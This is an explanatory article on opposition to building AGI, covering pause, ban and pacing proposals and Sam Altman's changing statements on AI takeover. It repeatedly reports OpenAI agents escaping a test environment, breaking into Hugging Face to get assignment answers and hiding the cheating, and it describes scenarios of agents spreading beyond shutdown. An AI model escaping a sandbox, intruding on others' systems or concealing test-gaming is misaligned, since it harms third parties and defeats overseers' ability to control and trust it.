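# Opposition to building AGI: Sam Altman, his critics and the movement to pause or halt frontier AI

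## What is being built, and what opponents ask for

Opposition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose movement of researchers, protest groups, company employees, unions and politicians who want to slow, pause or ban the building of AI systems that could match or surpass people. Its main targets are OpenAI (headed by Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. The movement first drew wide public attention in March 2023 with an open letter. By the autumn of 2026 it had held marches in San Francisco and had advocates in Congress and many sympathisers inside the companies. Its members differ in what they fear and what they ask for, although their demands have similar names.

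### The terms

An incident that became public in July 2026 illustrates several of the definitions. More than a thousand OpenAI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own) escaped a closed test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

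AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One such system could draft a contract about as well as a lawyer and repair a payroll program about as well as a programmer. Definitions differ, and reporters word even OpenAI's differently. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI that outperforms humans across *most* economically valuable work, while Fortune (2026) reports an earlier version that covered *all* such work, a stricter standard. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Researchers who spoke to the Australian magazine Information Age replied that no definition is stable enough to judge by, and that there may never be a single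 test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard the group sets for employees.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. It would be as far ahead of humans in physics, programming, persuasion and military planning as chess programs have been in chess for decades. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont includes the danger in his definition, describing superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control".

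Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and the work of building its successors. On 17 November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models that no rival beat on both score and cost. The order depends on the test. Nine days later, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law, though they found it weak at software engineering.

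Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), distinguishes goal alignment (whether the system tries to do its task) from value alignment (whether it keeps to sound principles when instructions conflict or the situation is new). The Hugging Face agents pursued their goal persistently and followed a rule against manipulating humans, but they broke into another company's computers, which went against the spirit of that rule. Pachocki thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

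Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests. The Hugging Face break-in fell well short of that, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a possible case in an essay that Axios summarised. In it, AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, at which point no single company could switch them off.

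Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building better AI. Amodei uses the term for the process already under way, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* keeps it for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor without help, and adds "We are not there yet". By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, while people still chose which problems to work on. OpenAI is at a similar stage. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI teams no longer hold office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

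### Five demands and four questions

Anthropic's staff wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Opponents' demands can usefully be sorted along similar lines, by what they would stop (training a model, releasing it or building data centres), what would trigger the stop, when it would end and who would enforce it.

A pause is a temporary stop to building more capable models. The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The protest group PauseAI (2024) also uses GPT-4 as the threshold, but defines it with numerical limits, including 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs during training). Instead of a fixed term, it proposes a treaty that would allow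 larger training runs only when their safety can be guaranteed. The group concedes that this may never happen, so its pause is hard to distinguish from a ban.

A conditional pause is a promise by one developer to stop if the others credibly stop too, so signing it does not require anyone to halt immediately. The group Stop the AI Race has made this its one demand and has tightened the wording. In March 2026, SFist (2026) quoted a version in which each chief executive would commit to pausing "if every other lab does the same". By the July march, the condition was that every other *major* lab in the world *credibly* does so, according to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* by the writer Sloan (2026), who took part. Anthropic comes close to accepting this demand. It "expects" that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Trazzi, who organises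 the protests, does not regard that expectation as a commitment.

A ban is a legal prohibition on a class of systems, usually superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two conditions for lifting one: broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely, and strong public buy-in. Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar want a permanent ban, along with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is close to what most people mean by AGI, and if Brockman is right, such a system is already on sale. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead uses the phrase "surpass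 human intelligence", which is a considerably higher bar.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Its best-known advocate, Amodei, runs one of the AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He wants companies to take the time to align and safeguard each model, and embedded evaluators (outside experts with employee-like access) to confirm that they have. The next step would be common limits among companies in democracies, followed, as far as possible, by an agreement with authoritarian governments.

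In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a letter on pacing that asked the US government only to help develop the tools for a slowdown. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were not calling for a change of speed now. State lawmakers writing on the letterhead of the New York State Assembly (2026) wanted the labs to act at once by jointly negotiating a pacing agreement that third parties can verify.

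Ordinary regulation lets development continue and sets rules for it. Much of it is voluntary or takes effect late. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), the US government's review of models before release is voluntary, and the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other members of Congress introduced a bill for voluntary safety guidelines on AI agents, Common Dreams reported.

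The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders (2026) proposed in March 2026, fits none of the five. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres but would not directly restrict the training of models.

| Demand | What stops | Trigger | End | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause (2023 letter) | Training beyond GPT-4 level | None; immediate | After six months or more | The labs, or governments if the labs do not act quickly |
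| Conditional pause (Stop the AI Race) | Frontier model development | A credible stop by every other major lab | Open | Open |
| Ban (2025 statement) | Development of superintelligence | None; immediate | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Open |
| Ban plus pause (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence; for a time, all advanced AI development | Passage of the bill | Ban: never. Pause: once a new regulator has working rules | A new federal agency; up to 20 years in prison |
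| Pacing (Amodei) | Nothing outright; companies take longer over each step | Capabilities outrunning safeguards | When safeguards catch up | Embedded evaluators, later governments |
| Ordinary regulation | Usually release, if anything | A broken rule | When the developer complies | A regulator |
| Data-centre moratorium (Sanders) | Construction and upgrades | Passage of the bill | When Congress passes laws on safety, jobs and local costs and expressly ends it | The Secretary of Energy |

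An invented case shows how much these differ. Suppose a company, Meridian, wants to start training a new model in January 2027. The run will use 10^27 operations in an existing data centre. Meridian expects the model to be somewhat better than today's best models at most office and research work, but not better than every human at everything. Its rivals are all training models too.

PauseAI's rule would stop Meridian at once, since the run is a hundred times over the limit. A pause like the one proposed in the 2023 letter would also stop it, but Meridian could begin in the summer. The conditional pause would not affect the run while Meridian's rivals continue, but if they all credibly stopped, Meridian would have to keep its promise to stop too. The 2025 statement's ban would probably allow the run, because the model falls short of the signatories' description of superintelligence. Sanders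 and Casar's pause would stop it, and the "match or exceed" definition very likely would too. Under Amodei's plan, Meridian could train with evaluators on site, but might have to wait before the next step up. The data-centre moratorium would matter only if Meridian needed more hardware halfway through, because it covers upgrades to existing sites.

Ordinary European-style regulation would not apply to Meridian until it put the model on the market. By using the model in-house to build the next one, Meridian could make considerable progress towards recursive self-improvement without releasing anything.

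*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a variant in which test results trigger the pause. If a developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work, and other developers pause related work once they are notified. Meridian could train until its model failed, and then its rivals would have to pause too.

### Why people object

Among opponents' motives, fear of extinction or loss of control gets the most attention, partly because people inside the labs share it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Other opponents worry mainly about jobs. Sanders's data-centre bill cites Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar work within one to five years. Concentrated power is a separate worry that would remain even if every system were perfectly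 obedient. Pachocki warns of a world where a few people with a large computer can do what once took thousands of experts.

Opponents also object to the local and environmental effects of data centres. Sanders's draft cites one in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans, and would give affected communities the right to refuse such projects. Others object to harm that they say AI is already doing. The campaign group behind Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* accuses the companies of stealing people's work and surveilling communities. Some critics regard talk of extinction as more hype for the industry and a distraction from these harms.

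People with these different motives often sign the same demand. Irreplaceable's walkout partners include National Nurses United, the climate campaigners of the Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch and Stop the AI Race. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke of Sussex, the AI pioneer Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among those calling for a ban on AI superintelligence. Trazzi quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the marchers come from the AI-safety world and half from groups opposed to data centres.

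Such coalitions gain numbers, but the same outcome would not satisfy all their members. If Meridian could prove that its model was aligned, Hubinger would be less afraid, but a nurse would still fear for her job. Sanders's moratorium would also stay in force, since it ends only when the law also protects workers, electricity bills and the climate. The 2025 statement accommodates these differences better than most because its condition of public buy-in makes room for people whose objection was never about safety.

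### Timeline

- **December 2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its call for a six-month pause.
- **22 October 2025:** Hinton, Bannon, Prince Harry and others call for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- **March 2026:** Stop the AI Race announces rallies at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI; Sanders drafts his data-centre moratorium.
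- **July 2026:** The Hugging Face break-in becomes public; more than 1,200 AI company employees ask for the means to pace development.
- **3 September 2026:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra; Sanders and Casar announce their bill to ban superintelligence.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei calls for pacing and commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators.
- **17 November 2026:** Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and the new GPT-6.2 Astra second.

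## How Sam Altman and other developers talk about AGI and machines taking over

People who worry that robots will "take over" may mean that machines will do the physical work, that AI will replace people in their jobs, or that AI will escape human control. Altman has written about all three, mostly in separate texts and in very different tones. In his essays, he describes robot factories as a source of wealth and job losses as a painful stage that people will get through. He uses the language of catastrophe only for AI that people cannot control, and he was doing so before OpenAI existed.

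### 2015: the end of the world, and great companies

In February 2015 Altman, who was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote a blog post titled *Machine intelligence, part 1*. In it he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He described a machine that would clear people out of the way without malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands, because most goals can make use of resources that people currently use. He gave no date, but thought it was sloppy to assume that such a machine was impossible or very far off.

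A week later, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called for governments to regulate AI development. He suggested that past a certain checkpoint, developers might have to use computers with no network connection, get a person's approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Eleven years later, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and got into Hugging Face.

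In June 2015 Altman told a technology conference that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime there would be "great companies created with serious machine learning". This is probably his most quoted remark about AI risk. He was half joking, but he had argued the first part seriously in February. In all these 2015 texts, "taking over" means AI escaping control, with little mention of robots or jobs.

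### 2023: "lights out", and a request for licences

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave Altman a far larger audience. In January 2023 an interviewer for the newsletter StrictlyVC asked him for his best and worst cases for AI. He said the best case was almost too good to describe and the worst was "lights out for all of us". In the short term, he said, he worried more about someone accidentally misusing a powerful system than about an AI waking up and deciding to be evil.

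A month later Altman wrote *Planning for AGI and beyond* for OpenAI. He defined AGI there as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a looser standard than the economic one OpenAI uses elsewhere. He predicted abundance, a faster-growing economy and new scientific knowledge. He also warned that a misaligned superintelligence, or an autocratic regime with a decisive lead, could do grievous harm to the world. He wanted a gradual transition. He thought outsiders might eventually need to review a system before its developer began training it, and the leading developers might need to agree on how fast to increase the computing power behind new models. He did not think society could or should stop AGI development permanently.

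On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee, where the discussion mixed up machines taking jobs with machines endangering humanity. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs, saying he expected AI to automate some entirely and to create better ones. He also described GPT-4 as a tool rather than a creature. The psychologist Gary Marcus, also a witness, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

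Altman's requests that day were the most concrete he has made to a legislature. He proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also proposed independent audits and a set of safety tests, including one to check whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild".

Six days later Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They wanted "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems, with people around the world deciding the limits democratically, but said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. They also raised the possibility of an agreement to limit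 how much AI capability could grow each year. They argued for building superintelligence because they expected it to lead to a much better world and thought stopping it would be harder and riskier than it looks. A week after that, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### 2025: agents join the workforce

*Reflections*, which Altman posted in January 2025, has a quite different mood. He was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and said it had begun to aim for superintelligence. He predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies could produce. This was the only kind of AI takeover he described, and he presented it as good news. He described no catastrophe and made no real request of governments. He discussed safety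 mainly as a reason to release systems gradually, so that society could adapt to each one.

Five months later, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." A singularity is the point when technology improves itself too fast for people to follow. Altman argued that it would feel gentle because each wonder would become routine before the next one arrived. He predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes, while intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant". He said scientists were already telling him they were two or three times more productive than before AI. He called the use of AI to improve AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

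This essay is the only one of Altman's major texts in which all three kinds of takeover appear. He describes robots running mines and factories, and "whole classes of jobs" going away while the world gets rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. To keep AI under control, he proposes first solving alignment, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which learns what keeps people scrolling and so overrides what they want in the long run. This is very different from a machine that wipes people out for their resources. He also made a point that has held up well, that a small misalignment does a great deal of damage when hundreds of millions of people use one system.

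By November 2025, OpenAI was more pessimistic about AI's effect on work. In a post quoted by Rediff (2025), it said the economic transition "may be very difficult in some ways" and "the fundamental socioeconomic contract" might have to change.

### 2026: two ways it could go very badly

In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) focused mainly on concentrated power. He wrote that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold that power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI would work for the second outcome. He expected periods in which developers, governments and international agencies would have to solve serious safety problems together "before proceeding further". He could also imagine giving up some of users' freedom to make society more resilient to AI-made pathogens and cyberattacks.

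TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* compared this with *The Gentle Singularity* and found the language much softer, as if the takeoff toward AGI had not yet begun. That reading held for about four months, until Brockman declared in September that OpenAI had reached AGI.

Altman gave a long interview to the podcaster David Senra on 23 August. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of the conversation, he feared both that AI would grow so capable that people lost control of it and that, in trying to prevent this, people would hand too much power to a few companies or individuals. He still preferred to learn safety from real use, accident reports and corrections rather than from laboratory rehearsals.

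Altman's two September posts followed Amodei's call for pacing. On 12 September he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, as Reece (2026) recorded in *Pacing the frontier*. That post contained no forecast and named no danger. Scribner (2026) reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* that Altman described two dangers on 14 September. The first was that humans might lose control of AI, which he called unacceptable because "we are unapologetically on Team Humanity". The second was that one person, company or country might use AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He saw a "narrow middle path" between the two.

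The path is narrow because reducing one danger can increase the other. A single well-guarded laboratory would be easier to supervise than a hundred, but whoever ran it would hold the power he warns about. If the models are spread widely, no one can dominate, but more people have to get safety right. Late in October, he argued against a single superintelligence on a podcast with Stripe's co-founder John Collison. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, connected that argument with OpenAI's picture of a future with a trillion AIs. Concentrated power is a human takeover by means of AI, which obedient machines make easier and which none of the usual three meanings covers.

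Altman's requests on 14 September were modest compared with those of 2023. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but did not think OpenAI had to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. Under his plan to pace development, training would continue, but OpenAI would write "explicit safety cases" (reasoned arguments that a system is safe enough) before starting any training run that it expected to increase capability significantly. These checks would come earlier than those in older company policies, which had mostly governed the release of finished models. A check at release would have come too late for the Hugging Face agents, which broke out during testing. In remarks reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he conceded that shifting effort towards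 safety would have a downside, but he thought it worth accepting to keep up confidence in American developers.

In *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), a Fortune interview published the next day, Altman called the break-in OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. He accepted the economic definition of AGI but said that focusing too much on the exact line can make people lose sight of "the magnitude of what's happening".

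| Text | Machines doing physical work | AI replacing jobs | AI escaping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine intelligence* (2015) | | | The whole subject |
| *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) | | Part of wider disruption | Grievous harm from a misaligned superintelligence |
| Senate testimony (2023) | | His first answer about nightmares | One of the proposed tests |
| *Reflections* (2025) | | Agents "join the workforce" | |
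| *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | Robots run the supply chain | Whole classes of jobs go | Solve alignment first |
| Posts of 12 and 14 September 2026 | | | One of two dangers; the other is concentrated power |
| *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) | | | The whole subject |

### The robots, and how the forecasts have fared

Altman's fullest passage on robots, in *The Gentle Singularity*, is about growth. He imagined that people would have to make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". If those robots could then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, they could build more robots, which could build more chip plants and data centres, and progress would speed up a great deal. He thought robots that build other robots "aren't that far off", and extended the idea to data centres that build other data centres. He expected the cost of intelligence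 to fall towards the cost of electricity as data centre construction became automated.

He did not connect this with loss of control, although the connection is easy to make. Today an AI that escaped would still depend on people to mine its metals and keep its power stations running, which gives people some control over it. A supply chain staffed entirely by robots would weaken that control even if the robots never rebelled, because people would no longer be necessary at any step.

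In the same essay, Altman predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". AI has since far exceeded that forecast. In September, an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carried a million-dollar prize. Altman told Fortune that he had not expected this so soon. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which sent the field into disarray, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI had been more cautious than Altman, forecasting in November 2025 that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

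Altman had also set a target in October 2025 of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI's agents fit that description reasonably well, since they are useful to researchers every day but still often need a person to step in on longer tasks.

Altman thought that robots able to do tasks in the real world *may* arrive in 2027. The year has not begun, and the forecast is worded so loosely that it could hardly turn out wrong. Industrial robots have welded cars for decades, and the robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had spent months loading sheet metal at a BMW plant in South Carolina. A fair test would be whether a robot can go into an unfamiliar kitchen or building site and do most of the work there. Altman gave no date for robots that build other robots, so nobody can judge that forecast right or wrong.

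Altman's predictions about the economy were less accurate. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he expected it to shake up the software industry quickly. Three years later, according to Huxiu, he admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of companies and people. He said that he himself still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list by hand, even though he has OpenAI's coding agent.

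Altman has tended to underestimate what the models would be able to do and overestimate how quickly people would reorganise their work around them. That record offers some comfort to people worried about jobs but not to those worried about control, because an agent can break out of a test environment even if businesses are slow to change how they work.

Altman addressed jobs more recently in a post with Pachocki, quoted in The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn*. They wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and that it would be both unfulfilling and dangerous. Calling it dangerous connects two worries Altman had mostly kept apart, the loss of work and the loss of human oversight, because people who stop doing the work may also lose the ability to supervise it.

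### The proposal of November 2026

On 30 November, four years to the day after ChatGPT's release, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The phrase had been in use at the company for a while. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns* quotes Pachocki using almost the same words in an earlier appeal for common standards. Early that month, Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* covered remarks in which Altman made the same point.

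They believe AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible. For them, this is a reason both to continue building smarter AI, which they call imperative, and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Signing up would not immediately require anyone to stop anything.

The limits could rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grew, and as people themselves became more capable. Altman and Brockman explain the reason for the limits in their post, which *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes at length. They argue that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

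This is a real change from the plan in *The Gentle Singularity*, which was to solve alignment and then spread superintelligence as widely as possible. Solving alignment would no longer be enough. The worry has some force even for an aligned AI. Such an AI might recommend a new financial system for reasons no economist can follow, after being right every previous time. People could still veto its recommendations, but they would have no basis for deciding when to, so the veto would be of little use.

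Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards in place. This puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas a conventional regulator would have to show that a model was dangerous. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

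The agreement has to be shared because a cautious laboratory would otherwise fall behind a careless one. Altman and Brockman point to OpenAI's pause in training in September, which they say came "at a real competitive cost".

A limit also needs a scale, and for that they propose perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki had made the case eight days earlier. A language model starts out by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Perplexity measures how surprised it is by text that it has not seen before. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th token that actually occurred a probability of *pᵢ*, then

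perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *pᵢ* )

If a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the formula gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Since lower is better, a limit on intelligence would be a minimum perplexity that no model may go below.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a single process, prediction, so better prediction is the thing to watch. He published OpenAI's scores even though they show competitors where the company stands. Altman called this the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped it would lead the field to "common limits".

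Perplexity has an advantage over the thresholds that PauseAI and others have defined by computing power. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations, and perplexity reflects those gains while a cap on operations does not. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made this point in a comment included in Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

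Mowshowitz welcomed the publication but had two objections. One was that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and so misses "at least half the picture". OpenAI's scores support this. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost three years apart and very different in ability, yet they differ little in perplexity, because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before they answer. If the labs had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have made most of the improvements in GPT-5.2. Pretraining has since picked up again, and the scores improve sharply from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and again to a model that OpenAI has not released.

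He also objects that scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that each needs 1,000 bits to reproduce it. One company cuts the passage into 500 tokens, which makes 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4. The other cuts it into 400 longer tokens, which makes 2.5 bits per token and a perplexity of about 5.7, so its model looks worse even though it predicts the passage equally well. Counting bits per letter would fix this problem, but differences in training data would still affect the comparison, and a developer under a legal limit would have an incentive to choose test passages that kept its score within the limit.

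The comparison "relative to people" has a more basic problem. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people predict text worse than even a small version of GPT-3. On this scale, AI passed humans years ago, before anybody thought of it as superintelligent. OpenAI can use perplexity to compare models with each other, but it would need another kind of test to measure the distance between a model and a person. It also can't tell from a perplexity score which abilities a model will have. In a comment that Mowshowitz also quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

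Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman also do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that the labs keep to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. They think society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed people. The education technologist Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that the proposal was "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, since a rule that made every developer prove its safeguards before each step would be severe, but it is a fair reading of the text so far. The invented company Meridian, about to start a training run in January, could not learn from the proposal whether it may begin.

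Reece contrasted the post with one that Amodei published on the same day, saying that Amodei cares mostly about how fast AI advances and Altman about how much smarter than people it gets. A limit on speed gives people time at each level of capability but never requires developers to stop. If the limit is instead on how intelligent AI can become, developers can advance as fast as they like until they reach it. The two limits are compatible, but a laboratory could accept either one without the other.

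### The other chief executives

Elon Musk was warning about AI before Altman wrote his blog posts. In 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that building AI was like "summoning the demon". He has since founded an AI company, and he talks about physical robots more than any of his rivals because his car company, Tesla, is developing a humanoid called Optimus. In October 2025 he told Tesla's investors that he wanted strong influence over the "robot army" he was building, and a month later he predicted that robots and AI would make work optional within ten to twenty years. He both fears machines and has plans for them, a combination also found in Altman's remark of June 2015. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Musk's whole comment was "Dario is right".

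Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind uses a stricter definition of AGI than OpenAI does. His requires all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including the ability to invent a scientific theory, so a program that can do most office work would not qualify. In 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, and thought its effect might be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution's and come ten times as fast. He has said he worries more about bad actors using the technology for harm and AI agents escaping their developers' control than about job losses.

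Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said the least about danger. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", and in November 2026 Meta said it was arriving. The takeover he argues against is economic. He says rivals want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on handouts. His remedy is to give everyone a personal superintelligence that helps them pursue their own goals. The letter does mention "novel safety concerns", in a sentence about being careful with what Meta releases openly.

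Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is the most systematic account of the risks by any of these men. He asks readers to picture a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", 50 million minds more capable than any Nobel laureate, which he thought might be only a year or two away. He then lists what a security adviser should fear from such a country. The AIs might have hostile aims of their own, or they might follow orders and help a terrorist make a weapon or a dictator seize permanent power. They might also put much of the population out of work, or change society too fast for people to adapt. He rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power, but thinks it could because training is unpredictable.

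Amodei thus treats escape from control, human seizure of power and job loss as separate risks, whereas Altman tends to discuss them in different years. The essay is also blunter about stopping AI development than anything by Altman. Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable because other companies would build the technology almost as quickly and authoritarian states would continue regardless. Eight months later, he was calling for the industry to pace itself.

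### What stayed the same in Altman's language, and what changed

Altman has never treated the dangers as a reason not to build. In 2015 he mentioned the end of the world and great companies in the same sentence, and in 2026 he described the duty to keep people in control as also being "the reason to keep building AI". Throughout, he has wanted outsiders to have a say, whether as code reviewers, auditors, voters or embedded evaluators. He had already raised versions of an agreed limit on frontier systems twice in 2023, so the idea was older than it seemed in November.

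Altman's view of who should act has changed several times. He wanted governments to regulate AI in 2015 and again in 2023, when he told the Senate that a licensing agency was his first choice. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By September 2026 he would welcome a federal framework but not wait for it, and in a speech to the UN Security Council he asked countries to adopt shared standards. The November proposal is addressed to other laboratories.

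Altman also describes the danger differently now. In 2015 and in January 2023 he spoke of everybody dying. In recent texts he writes about people losing control, or a few people gaining too much of it, and the phrase "Team Humanity" has replaced "lights out". The newer wording is calmer but covers more. A world in which everyone is alive and well fed, but machines that nobody understands make every important decision, would count as a catastrophe under the November 2026 proposal but not under the 2015 blog post. In the proposal, he and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its own future, which is a departure from his earlier essays.

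## What Sam Altman's critics object to

Altman and Brockman declared that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Landymore thought the news could have come from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, since the head of one of the biggest AI companies was complaining about the speed of AI. "If only there was someone who could do something about it," Landymore wrote.

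Altman's critics have at least three other complaints. They say nobody should trust him with decisions of this size, OpenAI abandoned its original charitable promise, and talk of doom is a way to sell AI or shut out rivals. People often make all these complaints together, although it is hard to believe both that Altman is knowingly building something deadly and that he made up the danger.

### Building what he says might end humanity

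Altman was already making his defence in May 2015, shortly before OpenAI was founded, when he emailed Musk to propose a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Ronan Farrow, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman pitched OpenAI as the good guys and Google, a for-profit corporate giant, as the bad guys. The pitch also persuaded scientists, including Sutskever, who turned down $6 million a year at Google to join.

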